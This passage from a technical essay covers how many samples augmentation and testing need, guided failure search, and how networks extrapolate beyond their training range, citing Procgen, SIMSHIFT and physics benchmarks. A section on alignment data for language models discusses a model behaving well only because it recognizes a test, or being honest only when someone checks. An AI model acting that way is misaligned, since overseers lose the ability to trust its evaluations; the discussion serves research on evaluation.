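| 2 | 900 | 2.2 | 11% | 6,600 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 0.07 | 93% | 290,000 |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | almost all | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

An evenly spaced grid needs only one sample per cell. Random draws need more because many land in cells that already have one. For ten parameters, the grid needs about 35 times fewer samples than random draws, but the difference hardly matters because the grid still needs hundreds of trillions.

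The circuit and diffusion problems of Wehenkel and colleagues each have two expert parameters and 2,000 synthetic examples. They belong in the second row, so about a ninth of the cells would be empty. Augmentation still worked very well on the diffusion problem, which may therefore need fewer than thirty cells per parameter.

### How close together samples have to be

The right spacing depends on how quickly the model's error changes between samples. Rescale every range to run from 0 to 1, and define the distance between two settings as the largest difference in any one parameter. Suppose the error changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance:

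$$|L(\theta,z)-L(\theta,z')| \le \Lambda\,\operatorname{dist}(z,z').$$

If the model does well at a sampled setting, its error at a distance $h$ is at most $\Lambda h$ higher. To keep this increase below a tolerance $\epsilon$, every point in the range needs a sample within $\epsilon/\Lambda$. One sample then covers a cube with sides of $2\epsilon/\Lambda$, and with $d$ parameters the user needs

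$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\Lambda}{2\epsilon} \right\rceil^{d}$$

samples. A cleverer arrangement can't save much, because the cubes still have to fill the whole volume. Thirty cells per parameter are right when $\Lambda = 60\epsilon$, meaning that the error could change by 60 times the tolerance from one end of a range to the other. Halving the tolerance doubles the number of cells per parameter, which multiplies the total for ten parameters by 1,024.

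Smoothness is one of two things that can make the count much smaller. If the correct output has $s$ bounded derivatives with respect to the parameters, and the learning method exploits this, the count grows roughly as $(1/\epsilon)^{d/s}$ instead of $(1/\epsilon)^{d}$. With $s=2$, and ignoring constant factors, 30¹⁰ cells become 30⁵, or about 24 million. Robotics problems often lack this smoothness, because a small change in friction can decide whether a foot slips.

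The other is that some parameters may hardly matter. A parameter whose whole range changes the error by less than the tolerance needs only one cell, so if three parameters out of ten matter, the count is 27,000. (Additive effects, discussed in the previous section, reduce it further.)

Worst-case search can't avoid this count in general. If a search has only loss values and a limit on how fast the loss can change, it can miss a narrow peak in any cube it has not tested. Search needs fewer samples when results on easy cases help locate the hard ones.

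### Measuring average performance

Supporters of random sampling reply that users seldom need a sample near every point. They usually want to know how often a model fails, which they can estimate by drawing new parameter values and counting the failures.

Suppose a model really fails on 0.1% of draws. The chance that it passes 3,000 independent trials is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497,$$

or just under 5%. If it does pass them all, the user can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The number of parameters does not appear anywhere in this calculation. In general, $n$ trials without a failure put the rate below about $3/n$ at this confidence level.

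A similar result covers losses that vary between 0 and some maximum $a$. From Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is less than $\epsilon$ above the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, about 600 trials give a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, and 15,000 give a margin of 0.01. The margin is wider if a rare failure can cause a very large loss. Multiplying the largest possible loss $a$ by 100 multiplies the number of trials needed for the same margin by 10,000.

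These guarantees cover a finished model on fresh trials. They don't tell the user how many samples it takes to train a model that passes. If training chooses one of $M$ possible models because it succeeds on all $n$ training samples, the chance that its true failure rate exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $M(1-\epsilon)^n$. It is therefore enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

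With a million possible models, a failure rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 17,000 samples. This number depends on the size of the model but, again, not on the number of latent parameters. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the formula gives 22 billion samples. Networks often generalize from far fewer, so the formula is a poor guide to how many samples they need. In practice, users train first and then run fresh trials.

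### The scenario approach

Robust control has a method that handles design and certification together. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach in the mid-2000s for controllers that have to work under uncertain physical parameters. It has two steps:

1. Draw $n$ values of the uncertain parameters, called scenarios.
2. Find the controller whose highest cost over those scenarios is as low as possible.

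The theory then limits the probability that a new scenario produces a higher cost than any of the sampled ones. Let $m$ be the number of quantities that the optimization adjusts, including the highest cost itself. If the problem is convex in those quantities, at most $m$ scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Now add one more random scenario to the $n$. It can break the solution only if it is one of the $m$ decisive scenarios among the $n+1$. All $n+1$ are equally likely to be decisive, so the average chance of a break is at most

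$$\frac{m}{n+1}.$$

For example, in the earlier calculation about friction on new floors, the range of measured values has two adjustable ends, so $m=2$ and the chance that the next floor's friction falls outside that range is $2/(n+1)$.

Campi and Simone Garatti later proved a sharper result. If $V$ is the probability that a new scenario breaks the solution, then

$$\Pr(V>\epsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{n}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

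For a violation probability of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this requires about 3,000 scenarios when $m=1$, 15,700 when $m=10$ and 117,000 when $m=100$. When $m=1$, there is no controller left to adjust, and the formula gives the same 3,000 trials as before. The number of scenarios needed grows with the flexibility of the controller, but not with the number of uncertain parameters in the simulator.

The convexity condition applies only to the controller, and the uncertain parameters may affect the cost in any way. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Later versions of the theory drop it and count the decisive scenarios after the optimization, but the guarantee is useful only if there are few such scenarios.

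### What a low failure rate can hide

Suppose a model fails inside a box that spans one tenth of each of ten parameter ranges. A random draw lands in the box with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so a user would need about 30 billion draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. With 3,000 draws, the user has a 95% chance of hitting a box only if it spans at least about half of each range.

If conditions in use follow the augmentation distribution, a failure with probability 10⁻¹⁰ seldom matters. But a single robot doesn't draw new parameters for every task. If its mass, friction and motor strength lie in the box where failures occur, it will keep failing until those parameters change.

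The example also assumes that a failure requires an unusual combination of ten parameter values, but many failures probably require fewer. If a robot falls whenever the floor is in the slipperiest tenth of its range and the load is in the heaviest tenth, the probability of a fall is 1% regardless of the number of other parameters, and 3,000 trials would include about 30 falls. The case for search is therefore strongest when a failure requires an unusual combination of many values.

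### When the test distribution differs

All these guarantees apply to the distribution that the trials came from. The density ratio $r(z)$, introduced at the beginning, extends them to another distribution. As long as the loss is never negative and the augmentation distribution covers the test range,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}[L(\theta,z)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{aug}}}[r(z)L(\theta,z)] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{aug}}}[L(\theta,z)],$$

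where $C$ is the largest value of $r(z)$. For the pendulum, $C$ is 3, so the average test loss is at most three times the average loss on augmented data. A model with a 0.1% failure rate on augmented pendulums would fail on at most 0.3% of the slow ones.

With ten independent parameters like this one, $C$ is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The same 0.1% then gives an upper limit of 5,900% on the test failure rate, which is no guarantee. Only one augmented sample in 59,000 falls inside the test range, so 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of including none.

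The bound describes the worst case, in which the model's entire loss comes from the small region the user cares about. A model that has learned the right rule may do equally well everywhere, as the augmented APHYNITY model nearly did on the pendulum. But the user can't rely on this with ten parameters unless some trials come from the test range.

$C$ is smaller when only a few parameters change. If three out of ten shift like the pendulum's frequency and the rest keep the distribution they had in augmentation, $C$ is 27. Drawing half the samples from a best guess at the test distribution and half from the wide range also limits $C$. It is then at most 2 if the guess is right, however many parameters there are, and at most twice its value with the wide range alone if the guess is wrong.

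### How many levels game-playing agents needed

Video games with generated levels provide some of the clearest evidence on how many samples training takes. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. A small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all.

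*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. The generator varies each level's layout and look, and where and when objects appear. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with the same number of game steps for each set. They began to generalize only at around 500 levels, and needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between familiar and new levels.

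Ten thousand levels is a lot for one simple game, but a grid would need far more. Fourteen independent quantities with just two values each already make more than 16,000 combinations, and there are many more possible Procgen levels than that. The agents must have learned rules that carry over between levels. This supports random sampling, but the test measured average scores and could easily have missed a rare kind of level on which the agents always fail.

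In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones. Larger networks also generalized better, so the number of levels needed depends on the size of the network as well as the game.

In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and had to finish each one to reach the next. They became competent on the first several levels, but their performance when the order was random showed that they had learned almost nothing that generalized.

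The usual test still limits training to 200 levels in easy mode and 500 in hard mode. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), strong algorithms such as PPO, which the 2019 experiments used, leave significant gaps in all 16 games under these limits. The limits are useful for comparing algorithms, but someone who just wants a good agent and has a fast generator can make a new level for every episode.

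### Failures that random testing missed

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents on each of two tasks and studied them once they had become reliable. In one task, the agent drove a simulated car on tracks described by 12 numbers and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it had to keep a simulated human body standing from a random starting pose.

| Task | Random episodes per failure (median) | Episodes with guided search (median) |
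| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Random testing would take about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one humanoid failure, more than the agent needed for its entire training. Finding a failure typically took 77 hours of computing time with random tests and 6 minutes with the search, plus 70 minutes to prepare the search.

The search worked because it learned from the failures of weaker agents. A final agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, but earlier versions of the same agent failed often. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those earlier failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. They then drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. This method assumes that the final agent fails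 in much the same way as its predecessors. A simpler method that only retried the starting conditions of old failures found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, which had learned to handle all of those conditions. DREAMTEST, described earlier, uses the training log in a way similar to Uesato and colleagues' method.

Finding failures quickly doesn't show how common they are, because the search deliberately looks in dangerous places. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each result with the density ratio between the original distribution and the one they tested on:

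$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\,c_i.$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution of tracks or poses, $q$ is the distribution that favours dangerous ones, and $c_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that includes every possible failure, but a good $q$ makes it much more precise. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

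This matters when choosing between good models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing gave no basis for choosing between those 36. The version chosen with the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The paper overstates the weakness of random testing in one place. If a model fails with probability $p$, the appendix puts the chance that $2/p$ trials contain no failure at over 50%. The formula just before this claim gives $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The error doesn't affect the experiments or the paper's main example, a self-driving car that must have fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. Showing this at 95% confidence by driving alone would take 300 million miles without a crash.

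Most of these results concern testing, but training the driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test made failures about 20 times rarer. The researchers chose the harder tracks by hand, so a user who knows what makes a task difficult may get much of the benefit of a search by shifting the training distribution toward harder cases.

### When only a few directions are useful

In some problems, most combinations of values are invalid. Random strings of atoms, for example, are seldom stable molecules. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (Lee, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) studies generative models that must produce valid designs unlike those in their training data. One common approach is to sample from the model, keep the samples that pass a validity check, and train the model again on those.

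They used a simple Gaussian model to show how this can fail. The generator's samples vary widely in familiar directions and only a little in $m$ other directions. A useful sample has to go unusually far in those other directions, which happens with probability at most $\eta$. It also has to point within an angle $\phi$ of the one direction where valid designs continue. The probability of both is at most

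$$\eta\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m-1}{2}\cos^2\phi\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and an angle of 45 degrees, getting a useful sample takes an average of at least 120 draws for 11 such directions, 220,000 for 41, and 700 billion for 101. The number of draws grows exponentially even though every useful sample is inside the region that the model can already generate. This growth comes from the narrow cone of valid directions, and the exponential term disappears as the angle approaches 90 degrees. Lee and colleagues present the model as an illustration of one way to fail, not as a general impossibility result.

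Their method favours samples for which a model of the validity checker is uncertain, while staying close to what the generator already produces. For therapeutic peptides, it found an average of 358 clusters of valid designs, compared with 60 for the best method that kept and retrained on its own samples. For drug-like molecules, the numbers were 144 and 89. These results support active search, but they depend on an automatic validity check. Physical parameters often don't need one, because almost any combination of mass and friction within sensible ranges could occur.

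### Broadening alignment data for language models

All the sample counts so far assume that someone has listed the parameters. Developers of language models have no such list for alignment training, which aims to keep a model acting as its developers intend. Most of this training has involved conversations and fairly small tasks, but the greatest concern is how a model would behave with much more power or independence.

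Some researchers therefore propose broadening the training data with scenarios in which a model could escape human control, run an important institution or reconsider its own goals. They would also vary details that shouldn't affect the model's decision, such as the scenario's length and setting. Supporters argue that even a small share of such examples gives the model direct feedback on decisions it would otherwise have to extrapolate from ordinary conversations.

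Critics object that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. A friction coefficient of 0.7 is between 0.5 and 0.9, but there is no obvious sense in which one conversation is between two others. There is also little hope of covering the space with samples, since in 1,000 dimensions, widening every range by 1% multiplies the volume by about 21,000.

The volume may be the wrong measure, for the same reason as in Procgen. If a model's decisions depend mostly on a few abstract features, such as whether an action is honest or follows instructions, varied examples could teach it to use those features in new situations. But a model can also learn finer distinctions. It may represent honesty when someone can check the answer separately from honesty when nobody can. If someone always checks during training, the results would not show whether the model has also learned to be honest when nobody can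 check.

Tests have a similar problem. A scenario about taking over an institution may look artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Some critics suspect that training on such scenarios made Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, better at recognizing tests, though the cause is hard to establish from outside. Whether a scenario is a test is a latent parameter with the same value in every synthetic example, and adding more scenarios doesn't help if that value never changes.

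Random trials remain valid even when nobody has listed the dimensions. If 3,000 randomly chosen real conversations contain no serious failure, and reviewers would have recognized one, the failure rate in such conversations is probably below 0.1%. A system that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 serious failures daily. The sample would also contain few or none of the kinds of decisions that worry people most, so the density ratio between a future with more powerful models and the sample could be very large.

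*Synthesizing training data*, an older proposal on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, is meant to avoid the need for a list of parameters. A network called the distinguisher learns to tell training data from the data the system meets in use. A second network, the synthesizer, learns to produce examples that the distinguisher classifies as data from use, and the main model trains on those examples. The distinguisher can detect a change in conditions that nobody listed, and the synthesizer then has to reproduce that change. When the distinguisher assigns a probability near 1 that a case is unlike anything in training, the system stops and alerts the user.

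The proposal also includes a form of worst-case search, in which the synthesizer is rewarded for realistic cases that the current model gets wrong but could learn to handle. Requiring that the cases be learnable serves the same purpose as regret. Arbital presents the scheme as evidence that the problem has no fundamental barrier, but concedes that the synthesizer's task is very hard. The synthesizer has to predict tomorrow's data from earlier days. This is plausible when changes are gradual, but much less so when a model gets a new kind of power for the first time.

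## How performance falls outside the covered range

A pendulum with a frequency of 5 lies outside even the augmentation range, which ends at 3.5. The density ratio there is infinite, so the bound from the previous section places no limit on the loss. More random trials don't help, because none will include such a pendulum. Any guarantee has to come from an assumption about how the loss behaves between 3.5 and 5.

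### A bound from smoothness

The usual assumption is the one behind the sample counts in the previous section, that the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance. Here the limit has to hold outside the augmentation range as well as inside it. A bound on the average test loss then takes three steps:

1. Pair each test condition $z$ with a condition $z'$ from the augmentation distribution, in any way that uses up both distributions.
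2. The losses in each pair differ by at most $\Lambda\,\operatorname{dist}(z,z')$. The average test loss therefore exceeds the average augmented loss by at most $\Lambda$ times the average distance within pairs.
3. This holds for every pairing, so choose the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}[L(\theta,z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{aug}}}[L(\theta,z)] + \Lambda\, W_1(p_{\text{test}}, p_{\text{aug}}).$$

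Unlike the density ratio, $W_1$ stays finite when the two ranges don't overlap. If every test pendulum had a frequency of 5, $W_1$ would be 3, because the augmented frequencies average 2.

A better model can't avoid this growth in error with distance if the user knows only that the system is smooth. Two systems can behave identically inside the range and differ beyond its edge, where the correct output rises at rate $\Lambda$ in one and falls at rate $\Lambda$ in the other. At a distance $h$ from the edge, the correct outputs are $2\Lambda h$ apart. Both systems produce the same training data, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and that prediction is off by at least $\Lambda h$ in one of them.

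In practice, nobody knows $\Lambda$ outside the range. A user can measure how fast the loss changes inside the range, but it may change much faster outside. For example, a pendulum that starts slightly faster than any in training may go over the top and spin, and data on gentler swings don't include that motion.

### Why the bound misjudges the pendulum

For a single parameter, the best pairing matches the slowest pendulum in one distribution with the slowest in the other, and so on up to the fastest. The slow test pendulums have an average frequency of 1.0 and the original training pendulums have an average of 2.3. Every test pendulum is slower than its partner, so $W_1$ is the difference between the averages, 1.3. For the augmented pendulums it is 1.0. (The encoder also trains on the original pendulums again, and with equal numbers of each the distance would be 1.15.)

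By this measure, augmentation reduced the distance between the training data and the test conditions by less than a quarter. Yet the test error of APHYNITY, one of the two hybrid methods, fell about elevenfold. Before augmentation, its mean squared error was about 0.07 on familiar pendulums and 0.41 on slow ones. A rise of 0.34 over a distance of 1.3 means $\Lambda$ was at least 0.26. If the retrained model's loss could change at the same rate, the bound would still allow a rise of 0.26 on slow pendulums, but the model's total error on them was only about 0.04.

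The bound is this loose because $W_1$ includes the distance to every fast synthetic pendulum, even though these do little harm. Performance on a slow pendulum depends on whether the training data include similar ones. A training set with frequencies only between 1.4 and 1.6 would have a distance of 0.5, half that of the augmented data, but would cover just a tenth of the test range.

A bound based on the nearest covered value fits the experiment better:

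$$L(\theta,z) \le \max_{z' \in Z_{\text{aug}}} L(\theta,z') + \Lambda\,\operatorname{dist}(z, Z_{\text{aug}}).$$

The slow pendulums are on average 0.5 away from the original training range, and the slowest is 1.0 away. All of them are at distance zero from the augmentation range $Z_{\text{aug}}$. The model then needs a low loss everywhere in that range, which training on the average loss doesn't guarantee. But the density-ratio bound also applies again once the range covers the test conditions.

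### How networks continue beyond their data

Smoothness limits how bad the error can get, but the actual error also depends on how the network's output behaves outside the training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network consists of linear pieces, so along any straight line it eventually becomes exactly linear. Keyulu Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the output of trained networks becomes almost linear a short distance outside the training data, and proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks.

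Suppose a ReLU network has learned the period of a frictionless pendulum, $2\pi/\omega_0$, from frequencies between 1.5 and 3.1. At 1.5, the period is 4.2 seconds and rises by 2.8 seconds for each unit by which the frequency falls. A straight line from there gives 7.0 seconds at a frequency of 0.5, but the true period is 12.6. If the network works with logarithms instead, the relationship is

$$\log T = \log 2\pi - \log \omega_0,$$

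which is already a straight line, so linear continuation gives the right answer. Xu and colleagues recommend building known nonlinear steps into the inputs or the architecture in this way, so that the network only has to learn something linear. Even then, the training data have to vary in enough directions to determine the line.

Katie Kang and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less familiar, predictions often moved towards a constant, usually one close to the best prediction possible without using the input. When the loss is squared error, for example, that is the average training value. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs matching the learned features less well, which weakens the activations and gives the network's constant terms more influence on the output.

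The two findings can both be right, because they concern different kinds of input. Linear continuation applies to inputs that grow without limit in one direction. Kang and colleagues mostly studied images, whose pixel values stay within fixed limits however strange the picture is. A recording of a slow pendulum is more like an image in this respect, because its angles stay within the same limits as a fast pendulum's.

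The frequency errors reported earlier for slow pendulums are consistent with answers that stay near the training range. Suppose an encoder gives the same frequency $c$, at least 1.5, for every slow pendulum. Its average relative error is then

$$\int_{0.5}^{1.5} \frac{c-\omega}{\omega}\,d\omega = c\ln 3 - 1.$$

An encoder that always answers 1.5, the lowest frequency in its training data, would have an average error of 65%, close to APHYNITY's measured error of 66%. The Hybrid-VAE's error of 117% is what an encoder would get by always answering about 2.0, which is between the edge of the training range and its average of 2.3. Other patterns of error could produce the same averages, so the agreement is only suggestive.

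Lukas Schott and colleagues saw this tendency directly in images in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, which includes the test with shifted shapes described at the beginning. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 methods on four datasets, and tested how well the models inferred properties such as position, size and colour. When a property took a value outside the training range, all the methods did poorly, and their predictions tended to fall within that range. They did worse on the more realistic datasets. If only one property was unfamiliar, however, the models still inferred the others fairly well.

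This kind of error is hard to notice in use. A predicted frequency of 1.6 for a pendulum looks ordinary even when the true frequency is 0.8.

### When the damping shifts as well

Expert augmentation widens the range of the frequency but takes the damping code, $z_a$, from the original recordings. Wehenkel and colleagues also tested the method when the quantity that $z_a$ encodes leaves its training range. In the reaction–diffusion problem, that quantity is a reaction constant $k$, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.005 in training and from 0.005 to 0.008 in testing. The diffusion coefficients shifted as before. Averaged over ten runs, the augmented models still performed much better than the original ones.

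The pendulum version of this test is harder to interpret because the paper gives two training ranges for the damping factor. The main text gives 0 to 0.3 for training and 0.3 to 0.6 for testing, but the appendix gives 0 to 0.6 for training. If the tested models had trained on the wider range, it would have included all the test values. The appendix probably describes the main experiment, in which the damping doesn't shift, and the researchers probably trained separate models on 0 to 0.3 for this test. The paper doesn't confirm this, so the diffusion result, whose ranges agree in the main text and appendix, is safer evidence.

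Further tests varied the size of the shift, and some shifted $z_a$ alone:

| Problem | Unaugmented quantity | Where augmentation helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Damping factor | While the shift was below about 1 |
| Diffusion | Reaction constant | Below about 0.008 |
| Circuit | Resistance | Throughout the tested range |

Beyond these limits, the augmented models perform about the same as the original ones. Wehenkel and colleagues note that when the shift in $z_a$ dominates, augmented models eventually become vulnerable to shifts in the expert parameters again.

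A change in the type of motion may explain the pendulum's limit. For small swings, a pendulum stops oscillating and sinks back to rest when its damping factor reaches $2\omega_0$. This threshold is 1 for the slowest test pendulums but at least 3 in the training range, so every training pendulum oscillates. No experiment has tested this explanation, and another is possible. With a damping factor of 0.6, an oscillating pendulum keeps only about 22% of its swing after 5 seconds and 0.25% after 20. At still heavier damping, two models could score about the same because little motion is left to predict.

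In one circuit test, the augmented APHYNITY model had lower error at resistances between 3 and 4 than in its training range of 1 to 3. Extra resistance normally makes a circuit's own oscillations die out sooner, so the unfamiliar circuits may have been easier to forecast. If so, error depends on how hard the new conditions are to forecast as well as how far they are from the training range.

### Engineering simulations outside the training range

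Recent benchmarks measure the same effects on a larger scale. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested neural surrogates, which are networks trained to replace slow engineering simulations, on hot rolling of metal, sheet metal forming, an electric motor's rotor and a heatsink. For each task, the researchers split the most influential design parameter into separate training and test ranges, at three levels of difficulty. The surrogates receive the design parameters as inputs, so unlike the pendulum encoder, they don't have to infer hidden values. The benchmark therefore tests only how well they predict the effects of unfamiliar parameter values.

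The researchers also measured how much the simulated results differed between the two ranges. They used the proxy A-distance, which is based on how accurately a classifier can tell two sets of data apart. It is near 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The table shows errors at medium difficulty for surrogates with ordinary training, calculated from the printed errors and improvements.

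| Task | Distance | Surrogate | Error in training range | Error in test range | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot rolling | 1.77 | GraphSAGE | 0.024 | 0.261 | 11 |
| | | Transolver | 0.028 | 0.939 | 34 |
| Sheet metal | 0.93 | GraphSAGE | 0.079 | 0.181 | 2.3 |
| | | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 | 1.1 |
| Electric motor | 0.31 | GraphSAGE | 0.234 | 0.308 | 1.3 |
| | | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 | 1.0 |
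| Heatsink | 1.77 | PointNet | 0.428 | 0.490 | 1.1 |
| | | Transolver | 0.225 | 0.560 | 2.5 |

Larger distances generally go with larger gaps in performance, as Setinek and colleagues conclude, but hot rolling and the heatsink had almost the same distance and very different results. Errors rose by a factor of 9 to 34 for hot rolling and at most 2.5 for the heatsink. Transolver's error hardly changed for sheet metal and fell slightly for the electric motor, but its rise on hot rolling was the largest in the benchmark. Within the training range, its hot rolling error had been close to GraphSAGE's, so validating on data from that range would not have predicted the rise.

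A model with a ratio near 1 can still perform poorly. PointNet's error on the heatsink rose by only about 14% outside the training range, but it was already nearly twice Transolver's within that range.

The benchmark also tested unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the user supplies design parameters from the test range without the simulated results. Training then adds a penalty that makes the network's internal representations of the training and test ranges more alike. On hot rolling, the best method reduced GraphSAGE's test error from 0.261 to 0.199, still about ten times its error in the training range. On sheet metal, Transolver's average error fell from 0.072 to 0.055, but its error in the stress profile through the sheet, which engineers use in practice, rose from about 0.03 to 0.13.

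### Forecasting at unfamiliar speeds

Physics foundation models are larger networks trained on many physical systems so that one model might forecast all of them. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five architectures on eight equations, including some for waves, fluids and chemical reactions. Each model received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

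The benchmark varied the complexity of the starting conditions and the spacing between frames. Keeping every $k$th frame has the same effect as multiplying all the rates in the equation by $k$, so frame spacing is a latent parameter much like the pendulum's frequency, and the model has to infer it from the input frames. The coefficients of the equations stayed fixed, but in one of the eight systems the complexity setting also changed a term in the equation by altering the pattern of the force that drives the fluid.

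Both quantities had five levels. Training used only the three middle levels, and only in matched pairs: small spacing with simple starts, medium with medium, and large with complex. The table gives results for the evenly balanced training set, averaged over all equations and models. The error ratio compares each test error with the same model's error on its training pairs for the same equation.

| Test condition | Relative error | Average error ratio |
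| --- | --- | --- |
| Training pairs | 0.225 | 1.0 |
| New pairs of familiar levels | 0.282 | 2.6 |
| New complexity level | 0.287 | 2.6 |
| New frame spacing | 0.428 | 4.8 |
| Both levels new | 0.419 | 4.8 |

Performance at a new complexity level was hardly worse than on a new pair of familiar levels, so distance from the training range explains little of the error for complexity. Performance at a new frame spacing was much worse, and adding a new complexity level made no further difference on average.

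With new frame spacing, the average error slightly less than doubled, but the average error ratio was 4.8 because some models had tiny errors to begin with. An increase from 0.01 to 0.08, which is harmless for many purposes, counts as a ratio of 8. The median ratio was only 1.9.

The effect also varied widely between equations. For waves, the error at both unfamiliar spacings was about nine times its level in familiar conditions. One of these spacings was smaller than any in training, so consecutive frames differed less and the forecast should have been easier. A model that had learned to infer wave speed from its input would probably have made smaller errors. For the Gray–Scott, Kolmogorov and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations, the error stayed about the same or fell in some unfamiliar conditions, mostly when the starting conditions were simple.

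Chu and colleagues then changed the proportions of the three training pairs without adding new ones. Training mostly on the most complex pair, rather than mostly on the simplest, reduced the error by about 7% on the training pairs and by about 3% at unfamiliar spacings. Changing how often each covered condition occurs thus did little for conditions outside the range. The benchmark didn't test whether adding the missing spacings to the training data would remove the gap, as augmentation nearly did for the slow pendulums.

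Under unfamiliar spacing, the average error ratio of pretrained models rose with size, from 4.2 for the small versions to 6.3 for the large ones. Models without pretraining averaged 3.2. Higher ratios do not mean that the large models were worse in absolute terms, because pretraining and size often reduced error more on familiar conditions than on unfamiliar ones, which raises the ratio even when both errors fall.

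### When the generator is wrong

All these benchmarks used simulations for both training and testing, so the generator was correct by construction. In real use, the generator can be wrong even at parameter values inside the augmentation range. If $L_{\text{real}}(\theta,z)$ is the loss on the real system, the smoothness bound needs one more term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}[L_{\text{real}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{aug}}}[L] + \Lambda\,W_1(p_{\text{test}},p_{\text{aug}}) + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}\big[|L_{\text{real}}-L|\big].$$

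The last term is the difference between the real loss and the simulated loss under the same listed parameters. More synthetic data from the same generator can't reduce it, and widening the ranges of those parameters may not help either.

Suppose a simulator varies friction but assumes a level floor, and the real floor slopes by 3 degrees. An object with a friction coefficient of 0.3 that starts at 1 metre per second slides 21 centimetres downhill but only 14 centimetres uphill. On a level floor, those distances would require friction coefficients of about 0.25 and 0.35. If the simulated range is 0.2 to 0.4, it includes both values, so each slide on its own matches a floor the simulator can produce. But every simulated floor has the same friction in both directions. A robot that estimates friction on the way down and relies on that estimate on the way up will overestimate the stopping distance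 by more than 40%. Adding slope to the varied parameters fixes this, but widening the friction range doesn't.

A learned generator can also go wrong when it extrapolates. APHYNITY's friction network uses ReLU units, which extrapolate linearly. This is correct for friction proportional to speed, but if the true force were air drag, which grows with the square of speed, the network would underestimate it at high speed. The top speed in training is 4.4 radians per second, while a pendulum with a frequency of 5 can reach 7. Extending the drag in a straight line from 4.4 to 7 gives a force about 14% too small, and the synthetic recordings would contain this error.

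Such mistakes are hard to find because the available data test the encoder and the generator only together. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest comparing the forecast error with the measurement noise. If the recordings determine the parameters and the error is clearly larger than the noise, some part of the model is wrong. This check needs a good estimate of the noise, and passing it on the training range doesn't show that the generator is right outside that range. To get some evidence of whether it is, a user could withhold the slowest training pendulums, fit the hybrid model to the rest, and compare its synthetic slow pendulums with the real ones.

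In *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) review what happens when synthetic data come from a wrong generative AI model. The data inherit the model's errors, which can distort averages, relationships between variables and rare cases. Analysts who treat such data as real also underestimate their uncertainty, because a larger synthetic sample looks like more evidence. Abdel-Azim and colleagues warn that poorly designed augmentation can amplify these errors, and they know of no recognized statistical framework for determining when augmentation beyond the observed data works.

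Some of the methods they review do remain valid with a wrong generator. Prediction-powered inference, for example, uses a model to label a large number of cases and then corrects the result with a small number of real labels. To estimate an average, it computes

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\hat y_i\big),$$

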